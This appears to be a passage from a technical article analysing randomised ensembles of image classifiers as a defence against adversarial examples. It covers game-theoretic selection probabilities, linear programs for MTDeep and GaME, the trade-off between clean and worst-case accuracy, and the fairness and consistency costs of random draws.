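The model's weakest part is its assumption that transfer is constant. Roy and colleagues tested a CNN and two simpler classifiers, a support vector machine and logistic regression, on MNIST, making 100 altered images with each attack. The transfer figures between different classifiers range from 0.006 to 0.93. The table lists 1.0 for each attack against its own target, where their definition of τ would require 0, so the figures probably show how much accuracy each attack removes.

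On that reading, the attack made for logistic regression removes 93% of the support vector machine's accuracy and 86% of the CNN's. The equal-product rule would then give a worst-case accuracy of about 7%. Using the CNN for 77% of images and the support vector machine for the rest would give about 12%. The most accurate classifier would then answer most often, the opposite of the constant-transfer result. (Roy and colleagues report accuracies of up to 0.5 in this experiment, which are hard to reconcile with the table on this reading.)

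### Attackers who tailor the change to each image

The calculations so far assume that the attacker uses one column of the payoff table for every image. A stronger attacker finds the most effective change for each image, given the selection probabilities. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) works out exactly when mixing two networks helps against such an attacker.

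Let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of images on which the attacker can make the first and second networks err. For some images, the attacker can fool either network, but no single change fools both, so the attacker has to guess which network will answer. Let s be the share of these images.

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, on attacked inputs alone, mixing the two networks gives a lower error rate than using the better one exactly when s is larger than the difference between e₁ and e₂. The best mixture then uses each network with probability ½ and has an error rate of ½(e₁ + e₂ − s). Otherwise the defender should use a single network.

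Their formula also extends the threshold rule to this attacker. A small shift from network 1 to network 2 lowers the error under attack at a rate of s − (e₂ − e₁), so this quantity replaces r in the rule. In an invented example, the attacker can fool network 1 on 50% of images and network 2 on 55%, and 15% of images require different changes for the two networks. The quantity is then 15 − 5, or 10 points. If network 2 is 2 points less accurate on clean images, mixing is better than using network 1 alone when α exceeds 2 ÷ 12, or 16.7%. Clean accuracy changes linearly with the probabilities, so there are still only three options to check when it is included: network 1 alone, network 2 alone and an equal draw.

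The result also rules out some partners. The attacker can fool network 1 on every image counted in s, so s can't be larger than e₁. If e₂ is more than twice e₁, then e₂ − e₁ is larger than s, and mixing can't improve accuracy under attack. For instance, a network that the attacker can fool on 40% of images gains nothing from a partner that the attacker can fool on more than 80%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag apply this reasoning to BAT, a defence from 2020 that later attacks broke. BAT paired a fairly robust network with one that an attacker could fool on every image. Its designers found that a 90/10 split worked best, but the theorem shows that such a split can't be the only best choice for two networks.

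### When one network should always answer

The threshold rule identifies three situations in which the defender should stay with the most accurate network.

- **Attacks are rare.** If α is below the lowest threshold, any mixture loses more on legitimate inputs than it gains under attack.
- **Attacks transfer fully.** If the attack that hurts the best network most leaves every other network with the same accuracy, r is zero and the threshold is 100%. Mixing then lowers clean accuracy without improving worst-case accuracy. With nearly full transfer, the threshold is still high. For example, a network that costs 2 points on clean inputs and gains 1 point under attack isn't worth using until α exceeds 67%.
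- **The most accurate network is also the most robust.** If it has the highest accuracy under every attack, any mixture does worse on every column of the table. In fact, it only needs the highest accuracy under the attack that hurts it most, because the attacker can use that attack against any mixture.

The adversarially trained MNIST networks show why the defender should check r for each partner separately. Under Carlini–Wagner, the CNN's worst attack, accuracy is 80.0% for the CNN, 60.0% for the HRNN and 90.0% for the MLP. Moving a little probability from the CNN to the HRNN would therefore make the system less secure, while moving it to the MLP would make it more secure. An equal draw among all three has a worst-case accuracy of 76.7%, lower than the CNN alone, and Sengupta and colleagues cite this case as a reason not to rely on equal draws. Using the CNN for 60% of images and the MLP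 for 40% would give 83.8%, although the Carlini–Wagner figures come from only 20 images.

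## Computing how often each network should answer

With two networks, a defender can find the best mix by shifting probability from one to the other until two attacks do equal damage. Trial and error becomes slow with three or more networks, because any of several attacks could be the most harmful, depending on the mix. Game theory lets the defender treat the search as an optimisation problem, which standard software solves almost instantly. The MNIST table is small enough to solve by hand.

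### A defender and two kinds of user

Sengupta and colleagues treat the choice of selection probabilities as a Bayesian Stackelberg game. This is a leader-follower game in which the leader knows how likely each type of follower is, but not which type it will face. With probability 1 − α, the follower is a legitimate user, who can only submit an unmodified image. With probability α, the follower is an attacker, who picks one of the attacks in the payoff table.

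When a legitimate user arrives, the defender and the user each receive a reward equal to the clean accuracy of the network drawn. When an attacker arrives, the defender's reward is the network's accuracy under attack and the attacker's is the fooling rate, and the two always add up to 100. For example, if the attacker uses the attack made for the CNN and the defender draws the HRNN, the defender gets 35.72 and the attacker gets 64.28.

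With pₙ and aₙ as network n's selection probability and clean accuracy, and A(n, u) as its accuracy under attack u, the score from the previous section becomes

(1 − α) × Σₙ pₙaₙ + α × Σₙ pₙA(n, u*),

where u* is the attack that the attacker chooses after learning the probabilities. The defender wants to maximise this score, but u* depends on the probabilities, which the defender is still choosing.

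### The program behind MTDeep

Sengupta and colleagues use a method from Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, who designed it for guards planning patrols against several types of robber. It builds the attacker's choice into the defender's optimisation problem. Each attack u gets a switch q_u, equal to 1 if the attacker uses that attack and 0 otherwise, and exactly one switch must be 1. A further variable, w, stands for the attacker's reward. With e(n, u) as the fooling rate and M as a large constant, every attack must satisfy

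0 ≤ w − Σₙ pₙe(n, u) ≤ (1 − q_u) × M.

The left-hand inequality makes w at least as large as the average fooling rate of every attack. For the attack whose switch is 1, the right-hand side is zero, so w must equal that attack's average fooling rate, and the chosen attack must be the most successful one. For all the other attacks, M is large enough that the right-hand inequality has no effect. If the rates are percentages, M = 100 is enough.

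The switches allow the attacker only one attack at a time, but this doesn't lower the reward the attacker can get. Once the defender has fixed the probabilities, the reward for a mixture of attacks is the average of their individual rewards, which can't be higher than the reward for the best one.

The objective multiplies probabilities by switches, so it is quadratic. Paruchuri and colleagues replace each product with a new variable to get a mixed-integer linear program, in which every formula is linear but some variables must be whole numbers. Such programs can take very long to solve, and finding the leader's best strategy against many follower types is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. L types with Q actions each have Q^L possible combinations of responses. In MTDeep, however, the legitimate user has only one action, so the number of combinations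 equals the number of attacks, which is three for the MNIST table.

### Why one linear program is enough

MTDeep doesn't need the switches at all. Because the attacker's and defender's rewards add up to 100, the attack with the highest fooling rate is also the one that leaves the defender with the lowest accuracy. The defender can therefore introduce a variable v for worst-case accuracy, require that v is no higher than the system's accuracy under any attack, and make the score as large as possible:

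```
input:     clean[n]     clean accuracy of network n
           acc[n][u]    accuracy of network n under attack u
           alpha        attack share

choose:    p[n] >= 0 for every network n, and v

maximise:  (1 - alpha) * sum over n of p[n] * clean[n]  +  alpha * v

such that: sum over n of p[n] = 1
           v <= sum over n of p[n] * acc[n][u]    for every attack u

return:    p, v
```

When α is above zero, raising v raises the score, so at the optimum v equals the lowest accuracy. The problem is a linear program, which fast algorithms can solve even when the table is large. The MNIST version has four variables, and a table with seven networks and 28 attacks would need eight.

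Rathbun and colleagues also use a linear program to find selection probabilities in GaME, but when their system lets several classifiers vote, they add the unmodified image to the list of attacks. The program then maximises the lowest accuracy across all columns, clean or attacked. On the MNIST table this would give the same answer as α = 1, because clean accuracy there is far above accuracy under attack, so it would never be the lowest column and would not affect the probabilities.

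The shortcut relies on a standard result about two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, explains that the best mixed strategy to commit to in such a game is the maximin strategy, which guarantees the highest reward whatever the opponent does. He adds that games in which the players' rewards always sum to a constant, such as 100, are effectively equivalent.

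The legitimate user does not break this condition, even though user and defender gain together and Sengupta and colleagues describe their game as non-zero-sum. The user has no decision to make, and clean accuracy adds the same amount to the defender's score whichever attack the attacker picks. It therefore affects which probabilities are best without changing the attacker's preferences.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) describes a formal test for games that behave like zero-sum games. A game passes if the two players' payoff tables can each be multiplied by a positive number so that every entry in their sum is one term that depends only on the row plus one that depends only on the column. Here the defender's table plus α times the attacker's table gives (1 − α)aₙ + 100α, which depends only on the network, so the game passes with any positive α.

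In a zero-sum game, the leader's best strategy is also an equilibrium strategy when both players move at the same time. So a defender who has chosen a payoff table and a value of α can use the same probabilities whether or not attackers can observe them. Korzhyk and colleagues studied this equivalence because real attackers may act without costly surveillance, leaving the defender unsure whether to model the game as sequential or simultaneous.

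### When the attacker's gain differs from the defender's loss

The single program can miss the best strategy if attackers care about more than the fooling rate. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the cost of mounting an attack may matter to the attacker but hardly at all to the defender. Their rewards then no longer add up to a constant, and the defender may be able to steer the attacker towards a less harmful attack.

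Suppose that α = 1 and that building the attack made for the CNN carries a penalty for the attacker equal to 5 points of fooling rate (an invented figure). The program above leaves out this penalty and guarantees an accuracy of 29.2% on the MNIST table. If the defender instead draws the CNN for just under 35% of images and the HRNN for the rest, the attack made for the CNN leaves an accuracy of 27.3%, but the penalty makes it slightly less attractive than the attack made for the MLP. The attacker therefore chooses the attack made for the MLP, which leaves an accuracy of 32.3%.

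To find such a mix, the defender can solve one linear program per attack. Each program maximises the defender's reward under constraints that make the attacker prefer that attack. The defender then keeps the best result. Conitzer describes this method for games in general. The method requires a good estimate of the attacker's costs. If the attack made for the CNN turned out to be free, the steering mix would have a worst-case accuracy of 27.3%, about two points below what the simpler program guarantees.

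### Solving the MNIST table

The calculations below use the MNIST table for the three networks without adversarial training. When α is near zero, the CNN answers every image. By the break-even rule, the HRNN becomes the first network worth adding once α exceeds 1.63%.

Above that value, the defender moves probability from the CNN to the HRNN until another attack becomes equally harmful. If the HRNN's share is h and the CNN's is 1 − h, the accuracies are:

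- attack made for the CNN: 11.63 + 24.09h
- attack made for the MLP: 47.54 − 23.46h
- attack made for the HRNN: 74.65 − 65.00h

As h increases, accuracy rises under the attack made for the CNN and falls under the attacks made for the HRNN and the MLP. Accuracy is the same under the CNN and HRNN attacks when 89.09h = 63.02, so h = 0.707. At that value, both attacks reduce accuracy to 28.67%. The MLP attack reduces it only to 30.95%, so the attacker has no reason to use it.

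The HRNN answers most images even though its accuracy is only 9.65% under the attack made for it. This works because the CNN keeps 74.65% accuracy under that attack, so drawing the CNN 29.3% of the time is enough to make the attack no more effective than the one made for the CNN. The HRNN offers less protection in return, keeping only 35.72% accuracy under the attack made for the CNN.

Adding the MLP can still improve this mix. The MLP has 36.37% accuracy under the attack made for the CNN and 38.10% under the attack made for the HRNN, both well above the mix's 28.67%, but only 1.96% under the attack made for the MLP itself. If the defender adds the MLP while keeping accuracy equal under the first two attacks, each percentage point of probability given to the MLP raises worst-case accuracy by about 0.08 points and lowers accuracy under the third attack by about 0.29 points. Worst-case accuracy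 stops rising when accuracy is the same under all three attacks.

Write c, m and h for the shares of the CNN, MLP and HRNN. Setting accuracy under the attack made for the CNN equal to accuracy under each of the other two attacks gives

63.02c + 1.73m = 26.07h (equal to the attack made for the HRNN)

35.91c = 34.41m + 11.64h (equal to the attack made for the MLP).

Solving these for m and h gives m = 0.221c and h = 2.432c. The shares add up to 1, so 3.653c = 1. The CNN therefore gets 0.274, the MLP 0.060 and the HRNN 0.666, and each of the three attacks leaves an accuracy of 29.16%. Sengupta and colleagues report 0.274, 0.061 and 0.665 for α = 1, which match these values to within 0.001.

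Adding the MLP lowers clean accuracy by 0.032 points and raises worst-case accuracy by 0.494 points, so it is worthwhile once α exceeds 0.032 ÷ (0.032 + 0.494). Using unrounded figures, this is 6.04%. The complete solution is:

| Attack share (α) | CNN | MLP | HRNN | Clean accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.63% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 99.10% | 11.63% |
| 1.63% to 6.04% | 29.3% | 0% | 70.7% | 98.82% | 28.67% |
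| Above 6.04% | 27.4% | 6.0% | 66.6% | 98.79% | 29.16% |

Almost all of the benefit comes from adding the HRNN, which raises worst-case accuracy by 17 points and lowers accuracy on clean images by 0.28 points. The MLP adds only half a point, which is less than the margin of error of about one point on each accuracy in this table. A defender could reasonably leave out the MLP if running a third network is inconvenient.

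### What an equal draw wastes

Drawing the three networks equally often gives a clean accuracy of 98.70% and a worst-case accuracy of 24.53%. The three-network mix in the table above does better on both, by 0.09 and 4.64 points. (Sengupta and colleagues give 98.2% as the clean accuracy of the equal draw, but the average of their three clean figures is 98.7%.)

The equal draw sends a third of the images to the MLP, although the attack made for the MLP cuts its accuracy to 1.96%. That attack is therefore the attacker's best choice. Under that attack, each percentage point of probability moved from the MLP to the HRNN raises the system's accuracy by 0.22 points, and each point moved to the CNN raises it by 0.46 points. The MLP also has the lowest clean accuracy, so moving probability away from it helps legitimate users.

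Drawing each network equally often leaves 40.8% accuracy under the attack made for the HRNN, 16 points more than in the worst case. This extra accuracy doesn't help against an attacker who can choose another attack. The computed mix gives it up by drawing the HRNN twice as often, which improves accuracy under the more damaging attacks.

Dropping the MLP and drawing the other two networks equally often would raise clean accuracy to 98.9%, but the attack made for the CNN would reduce accuracy to 23.7%, slightly less than with all three networks. The CNN and HRNN need unequal shares because their weaknesses aren't symmetrical.

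The equal draw can be worse than no randomisation. It beats using the CNN alone only when α is above 3.0%, whereas the best mix of the CNN and HRNN beats the CNN alone from 1.63%.

### Why the best mix changes in jumps

As attacks become more common, the probabilities stay fixed over a whole range of α and then change abruptly. α affects only how the defender weighs clean accuracy against worst-case accuracy, not which combinations of the two are possible.

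For any fixed mix, the score falls linearly from the mix's clean accuracy at α = 0 to its worst-case accuracy at α = 1. The CNN alone scores 99.10 − 87.47α, and the best mix of the CNN and HRNN scores 98.82 − 70.15α. The CNN's score starts higher but falls faster, so the mix scores higher once α exceeds 1.63%.

Infinitely many mixes lie between these two, but a linear program always has a best solution at a corner of the set of allowed choices, which has finitely many corners. At a corner, the number of networks in use usually equals the number of attacks tied for most harmful. All three MNIST solutions fit this pattern, with one, two and three of each. At a crossing point, all mixes between the two corners tie. For example, at the 1.63% threshold, any share for the HRNN between 0% and 70.7% gives the same score.

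The next table compares the scores at four values of α.

| Mix | α = 1% | α = 3% | α = 10% | α = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN alone | 98.23 | 96.48 | 90.35 | 11.63 |
| CNN 29.3%, HRNN 70.7% | 98.12 | 96.71 | 91.80 | 28.67 |
| CNN 27.4%, MLP 6.0%, HRNN 66.6% | 98.09 | 96.70 | 91.82 | 29.16 |
| Equal draw | 97.96 | 96.47 | 91.28 | 24.53 |

Because the solution changes only at the thresholds, a rough estimate of α is often enough. A defender who can't tell whether attacks make up 10% or 60% of inputs should use the same mix for both. Near a threshold, choosing the neighbouring mix makes little difference, because the two lines are close together there. For larger errors on this table, underestimating α is worse than overestimating it. A defender who expects 1% attacks and receives 10% loses about 1.5 points by using the CNN alone, while one who expects 10% and receives 1% loses about 0.14.

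### Checking a solution

To check a proposed mix without solving the program again, a defender can compute its average accuracy under every attack in the table and confirm that the lowest equals v. This catches an attack missing from the program or a mistyped figure, but it doesn't show that the mix is the best one, since any mix passes if the defender calculates its v correctly.

To rule out a better mix, the defender also has to test the networks that the mix leaves out. The test requires nonnegative weights, summing to 1, on the attacks tied for most harmful, chosen so that every network in use has the same score. A network's score is (1 − α) times its clean accuracy plus α times its weighted average accuracy under those attacks. If no unused network scores higher, the mix is optimal, because no mixture of networks can exceed the common score under those weights and the proposed mix already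 achieves that score against the worst attack.

These weights are the attacker's best mixed strategy. As Rathbun and colleagues note, they come from the dual of the linear program, a companion problem that optimises the attacker's choices instead of the defender's. Many solvers return the dual values along with the solution. In the program above, these values add up to α, so dividing them by α gives the weights.

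The mix of 29.3% CNN and 70.7% HRNN illustrates the check. Attacks made for the CNN and the HRNN are equally effective against this mix, which never uses the MLP.

| α | Weight on the attack made for the CNN | Weight on the attack made for the HRNN | Score of CNN and HRNN | Score of MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 96.71 | 96.45 |
| 10% | 77.0% | 23.0% | 91.80 | 92.15 |

At α = 3%, the MLP scores lower than the networks in use, so leaving it out is correct. At α = 10%, it scores higher, so the mix is no longer the best. This agrees with the 6.04% threshold. When the mix has only one network, the test reduces to the break-even rule.

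The three-network mix uses every network, and the defender only needs to find suitable weights. For α = 1, the weights are 62.8% on the attack made for the CNN, 21.7% on the attack made for the MLP and 15.4% on the attack made for the HRNN. Every network has 29.16% accuracy against this mixture of attacks, so no selection probabilities can guarantee higher accuracy.

One of MTDeep's published error rates is too high for an optimal mix. For the adversarially trained MNIST networks at α = 1, Sengupta and colleagues report an error rate of about 24% for MTDeep and 20% for the CNN alone. An optimal mix can't be worse than a single network, because always drawing that network is one of the options. The program's solution is close to the 60/40 mix of CNN and MLP from the previous section, with an error rate of 16.0%. The 24% may be for the equal draw, whose error rate is 23.3%.

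## Deciding how much accuracy on legitimate inputs to give up

The linear program computes the best selection probabilities for a given α, which the defender must choose. The defender can estimate α from how often attacks occur and how much harm they do. Alternatively, the defender can set a minimum clean accuracy or treat clean input as one more attack. Each method gives a point on the trade-off curve, which shows the highest worst-case accuracy attainable at each level of clean accuracy.

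### The trade-off curve for the ImageNet networks

Solving the program for every value of α, using MTDeep's ImageNet table as printed, gives six mixes. The last row shows an equal draw for comparison.

| Mix | Clean accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Best when α is |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 alone | 95.5% | 16.0% | below 5.4% |
| ResNet-152 50%, GoogLeNet 50% | 94.4% | 35.3% | 5.4% to 8.0% |
| ResNet-152 36%, GoogLeNet 35%, VGG-F 29% | 94.0% | 40.1% | 8.0% to 39% |
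| VGG-19 47%, GoogLeNet 25%, ResNet-152 19%, VGG-F 9% | 93.3% | 41.1% | 39% to 66% |
| VGG-19 46%, GoogLeNet 23%, ResNet-152 17%, CaffeNet 14% | 92.0% | 41.8% | 66% to 82% |
| VGG-19 40%, GoogLeNet 24%, ResNet-152 19%, CaffeNet 17% | 91.7% | 41.9% | above 82% |
| Equal draw among all six | 91.7% | 35.4% | never |

Blending the probabilities of two neighbouring mixes gives the points between them, which lie on a straight line.

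The first gains in security require giving up little clean accuracy. Moving from ResNet-152 alone to the even split with GoogLeNet raises worst-case accuracy by 19.3 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.1. Adding VGG-F raises worst-case accuracy by another 4.8 points and lowers clean accuracy by another 0.4. Further gains require giving up much more clean accuracy per point. The mix that Sengupta and colleagues publish for α = 1 has 1.8 points more worst-case accuracy than the three-network mix and 2.2 points less clean accuracy. It sends 17% of images to CaffeNet, the least accurate network, which accounts for more than half of the mix's total loss of accuracy on clean images.

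The equal draw has the same clean accuracy as the α = 1 mix, but its worst-case accuracy is 6.5 points lower. The three-network mix has higher clean and worst-case accuracy than the equal draw.

Correcting the table's swapped rows and columns leaves the shape of the curve much the same. The best three-network mix still uses ResNet-152, GoogLeNet and VGG-F, now at 32%, 44% and 24%, with 93.9% clean accuracy and 39.6% worst-case accuracy. Switching from it to the new α = 1 mix raises worst-case accuracy by 1.4 points and lowers clean accuracy by 2.4 points.

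The swap matters much more to a defender who has already deployed a mix from the printed table. On the corrected table, the worst-case accuracy of the published α = 1 mix drops from 41.9% to 35.3%, because the attack made for VGG-19 transfers to the other networks better than the printed figures suggest. The printed three-network mix drops only from 40.1% to 38.7%, so the α = 1 mix's advantage of almost two points over it appears only in the faulty table.

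### Estimating the attack share

Sengupta and colleagues describe α both as the probability of an attack and as the relative importance of the attacker. These can be very different numbers. Let f be the share of inputs that are attacks, H the cost of an error on an attacked input, and L the cost of an error on a legitimate one. The average cost per input is

(1 − f) × L × (clean error rate) + f × H × (error rate under attack).

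Minimising this cost is the same as maximising the score from the earlier sections with

α = fH ÷ [fH + (1 − f)L].

The ratio of H to L can outweigh the frequency, as these invented cases show.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | H ÷ L | α | Best choice on the printed ImageNet table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 2.4% | ResNet-152 alone |
| 5% | 1 | 5.0% | ResNet-152 alone |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | ResNet-152 alone |
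| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 9.1% | Three-network mix |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% | Mix of VGG-19, GoogLeNet, ResNet-152 and VGG-F |

The fourth case could describe a bank that spends £10 of staff time on each misread honest cheque and loses £1,000 on each altered cheque that gets through. If the bank set α to the frequency of altered cheques alone, 0.1%, it would use its best network to read every cheque.

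Frequency is hard to estimate when attacks are rare. Suppose a screening tool catches a share d of attacks and wrongly flags a share a of legitimate inputs. If it flags a share q of all traffic, then

f = (q − a) ÷ (d − a).

With q = 2%, d = 60% and a = 1%, f is 1.7%. If the false alarm rate a is really 1.5%, f is 0.9%, and if it is 1.9%, f is below 0.2%. The catch rate d is uncertain too, because the defender can measure it only on known attacks, and a new attack that the tool never flags adds nothing to q.

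Past traffic also reflects how attackers behaved against the old system. A stronger defence may drive them away, or they may send more attempts to make up for the failures. The cost H is also an average. Accuracy under attack counts every wrong label equally, but a bank loses far more when a 1 is misread as a 9 than when it is misread as a 2.

### What a wrong estimate costs

In tests of MTDeep, the system's accuracy stayed within 3 points of the best possible when the true α was up to 50% above or below the assumed value.

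The loss is small because the same mix stays best over a wide stretch of the trade-off curve. The three-network mix is best from about 8% to about 39%, so a defender who assumes 20% loses nothing if the true value is between 10% and 30%. If the true value falls where a different mix is best, a defender whose assumption is off by up to 50% still loses at most 0.8 points on the printed ImageNet table. The largest loss occurs when the defender assumes just over 66% and the true value is half that.

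But an error of 50% is modest, given how uncertain both the frequency and the cost can be. The next table shows how much score a defender loses by keeping one mix, compared with using the best mix for the true α.

| Mix in use | True α = 0 | 1% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 alone | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 11.5 | 25.9 |
| Three-network mix | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Published α = 1 mix | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
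| Equal draw | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 6.5 |

The three-network mix never scores more than 1.8 points below the best choice, whatever the value of α. The loss is always largest at one end of the range, because a fixed mix's score changes linearly with α while the best attainable score curves upwards. A defender who has these six networks and no idea of α could reasonably use this mix, but one who is confident that α is well below 5% should stay with ResNet-152.

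### Setting a floor on clean accuracy

A defender who can't estimate α may still know how much clean accuracy users or a contract require. The program then maximises worst-case accuracy subject to that floor:

```
maximise:  v

such that: sum over n of p[n] = 1,  p[n] >= 0
           v <= sum over n of p[n] * acc[n][u]    for every attack u
           sum over n of p[n] * clean[n] >= floor    (the added constraint)
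```

The added constraint is linear, so the problem is still a linear program.

Take a floor of 94% on the printed ImageNet table. It falls between the even split of ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, at 94.4%, and the three-network mix, at just under 94.0%. The answer is therefore a blend of the two, in which the attacks made for ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet do equal damage. Write g for GoogLeNet's share and x for VGG-F's, with ResNet-152 taking the rest. GoogLeNet is 2.2 points less accurate than ResNet-152 on clean images and VGG-F is 2.6 points less accurate, so the two conditions are

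2.2g + 2.6x = 1.5 (clean accuracy is exactly 94%)

66.9g + 34.5x = 33.5 (the two attacks do equal damage).

The solution selects GoogLeNet with probability 36%, VGG-F with 27% and ResNet-152 with 37%. Its worst-case accuracy is 39.8%. The attack made for VGG-F leaves accuracy at 40.9%, so it isn't the attacker's best choice.

Choosing an accuracy floor implicitly sets α. A floor between two mixes on the curve gives the same trade-off as the α at which those mixes score equally.

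| Floor | Worst-case accuracy | Implied α |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 24.8% | 5.4% |
| 94% | 39.8% | 8.0% |
| 93.5% | 40.8% | 39% |
| 93% | 41.3% | 66% |
| 92% | 41.8% | 66% |

Lowering the floor on legitimate-input accuracy from 95% to 94% gains 15 points of worst-case accuracy, while lowering it from 94% to 93% gains only 1.5. A defender who picks a round number in advance can easily miss a large gain or give up accuracy for a small one, and so should check how worst-case accuracy changes on both sides of a proposed floor before fixing it.

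The floor also works badly when attacks are rare, because the program will lower accuracy on legitimate inputs all the way to the floor for any gain in worst-case accuracy, however small. If α is actually 2%, the 94% mix scores a full percentage point lower than ResNet-152 alone.

The guarantee depends on the clean accuracies in the table being correct. If VGG-F's clean accuracy is 83.3%, as Chatfield and colleagues' error rate implies, rather than the 92.9% in MTDeep's table, the mix above has a clean accuracy of 91.4% and misses its floor by 2.6 points. Sampling error is smaller, at about 0.2 points for 50,000 images, but a defender with a contractual minimum should still set the floor slightly above that minimum to allow for it.

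### Treating clean input as one more attack

GaME's program counts the unmodified image as one of the attacks, so it needs neither α nor a floor. Rathbun and colleagues included the unmodified image because some versions of GaME can reject an image as suspicious, and a rejected attack counts as a success for the defender. Without it, the best strategy would be to reject every image, which gives 100% accuracy under attack and 0% on clean images.

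For systems that can't reject images, the clean column often has no effect, as on the MNIST table. The lowest clean accuracy in the ImageNet table is 83.6%, about twice the highest attainable worst-case accuracy of 41.9%, so the program again returns the α = 1 mix and gives legitimate users no weight. The column probably had no effect either when Rathbun and colleagues drew a single classifier for each CIFAR-10 image. Their computed mix had a clean accuracy of about 86% and a worst-case accuracy of 56.4%, against 89% and 51.6% when every classifier was equally likely to be drawn. On Tiny ImageNet the computed mix was better on clean images as well, with 72% against 56.5%. But its worst-case accuracy was only 22.4%, so the clean column can't have been the reason its clean accuracy stayed high.

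When the clean column does take effect, the method gives a point of clean accuracy the same weight as a point of worst-case accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with up to five classifiers voting, GaME had 96.2% clean accuracy and 61.2% worst-case accuracy. The version that can reject images had 82.9% and 82.3%, which are almost equal, as one would expect if the clean column is among the lowest. Rejection lowers accuracy on legitimate inputs by 13.3 points and raises it under attack by 21.1. By the break-even rule, this trade is worthwhile only when α exceeds about 39%.

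The method suits a defender who expects constant attacks, or who mainly needs to stop the program from choosing something absurd. It is a poor way to protect legitimate users when attacks are occasional.

### Which users bear the errors

All three methods use average clean accuracy, which can hide large losses for a few users. VGG-F is 2.6 points less accurate than ResNet-152 in MTDeep's table. That gap could be spread evenly over all 1,000 ImageNet categories, or it could come entirely from 26 categories that ResNet-152 always labels correctly and VGG-F always gets wrong. In both cases, VGG-F would add only 0.7 points to the average loss, but in the second, the three-network mix would lower accuracy by 29 points in each of those 26 categories.

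A defender can check for this by recording clean accuracy separately for each category or group of users. If some are especially important, the program can include a floor for each of them alongside the overall floor. Each floor is a linear constraint, but together they may be too strict for any mix to meet. Accuracy figures for small groups are also noisy. The ImageNet validation set used for MTDeep has 50,000 images, an average of 50 per category, so the margin of error for a single category can reach 14 points, and some categories will look bad by chance.

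Two networks with the same average accuracy can also fail on different inputs. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) studies the replacement of an old model by a new one, and defines the negative flip rate as the share of inputs that the old model labels correctly and the new one gets wrong. The same measure works for random selection, with the best network as the old model and the randomly selected network as the new one. The loss in average accuracy is the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate, which is the share of inputs that only the selected network gets right.

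The published accuracies of ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet are consistent with a negative flip rate of 2.2% to 6.7% and a positive flip rate of 0% to 4.5%. Whatever the flip rates, drawing the two networks equally often lowers average accuracy by 1.1 points compared with using ResNet-152 alone. But the draw could decide whether the answer is right for anywhere from 2.2% to 11.2% of images. Measuring that share requires running both networks on the same labelled images.

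In medical imaging, the amount of disagreement between similarly accurate models seems to vary widely. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each of four network types on each of five datasets. The copies differed only in the starting weights of their last layer. All but two of the 1,000 models had accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of the best copy of the same type. Yet the share of images on which at least one copy dissented ranged from 1.2% for one network type on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. The disagreement was concentrated on particular images, so only some patients faced an arbitrary result.

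The 50% figure overstates what a defender would see with three networks, because an image counts as unstable if just one of 50 networks classifies it differently. On the other hand, a defender who mixes networks deliberately chooses ones that differ in more than their starting weights. Lockfisch and colleagues also compared a small and a large version of one network type on X-rays. Average accuracy differed by only 0.2 points, but 5.2% of images changed from stable to unstable or the reverse. Replacing one network in a mix with an equally accurate one could therefore move errors to other patients without noticeably changing average accuracy.

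Disagreement between models may still be milder than the worst case. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that the severity of disagreement depends on how much the models' predictions overlap, not simply on how many distinct, equally good models exist.

### Different answers to the same input

Random selection can give a person different answers each time they submit the same input if the networks disagree on it, whereas a single network always gives the same answer. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses pairwise disagreement, the average disagreement between pairs of models on one input. When the selection probabilities are unequal, a weighted version is more useful. It gives the chance that two submissions of the same input get different labels, which is 1 minus the sum of the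 squared label probabilities. Each label's probability is the sum of the selection probabilities of the networks that give it.

Suppose ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet label a photograph correctly and VGG-F doesn't. The three-network mix picks one of the first two 71% of the time and VGG-F 29% of the time, so two submissions of the photograph get different labels 41% of the time. The mix's expected accuracy on the photograph is 71%, but the defender can detect the inconsistency only by looking at single images.

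How much this matters depends on the decision. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a loan that one model refuses and an equally accurate model would approve, which may give the applicant grounds to challenge the refusal. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites research in which people considered such arbitrariness unfair. A random draw makes the problem easier to see, since the applicant can apply twice and get both answers.

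Fairness is another argument for randomising. *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2017) points out that a single fixed boundary gives different outcomes to two people who fall just on either side of it. Drawing from several boundaries gives them similar chances, but it doesn't help the person who loses the draw. The argument seems stronger for frequent, low-stakes decisions, where luck evens out, than for a diagnosis or a mortgage.

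Inconsistent answers are a security problem too. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) notes that a random classifier with 99% accuracy on each input will probably make an error within a few hundred attempts. In the three-network mix, an altered image that fools only GoogLeNet has a 35% chance of succeeding on one attempt and an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in five. The payoff table scores each attempt separately, so it understates the danger when attackers can resubmit freely. Legitimate users can also benefit from resubmitting, but only if they notice the error.

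A defender could use a secret key to tie the draw to the input, so that an identical file always goes to the same network. An attacker would then be unable to get a new draw by resubmitting the same file, but could still get one by changing another pixel. Nearly identical legitimate inputs could also still get different answers. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* reports that an earlier method for making random classifiers deterministic typically gave similar individuals very different predictions.

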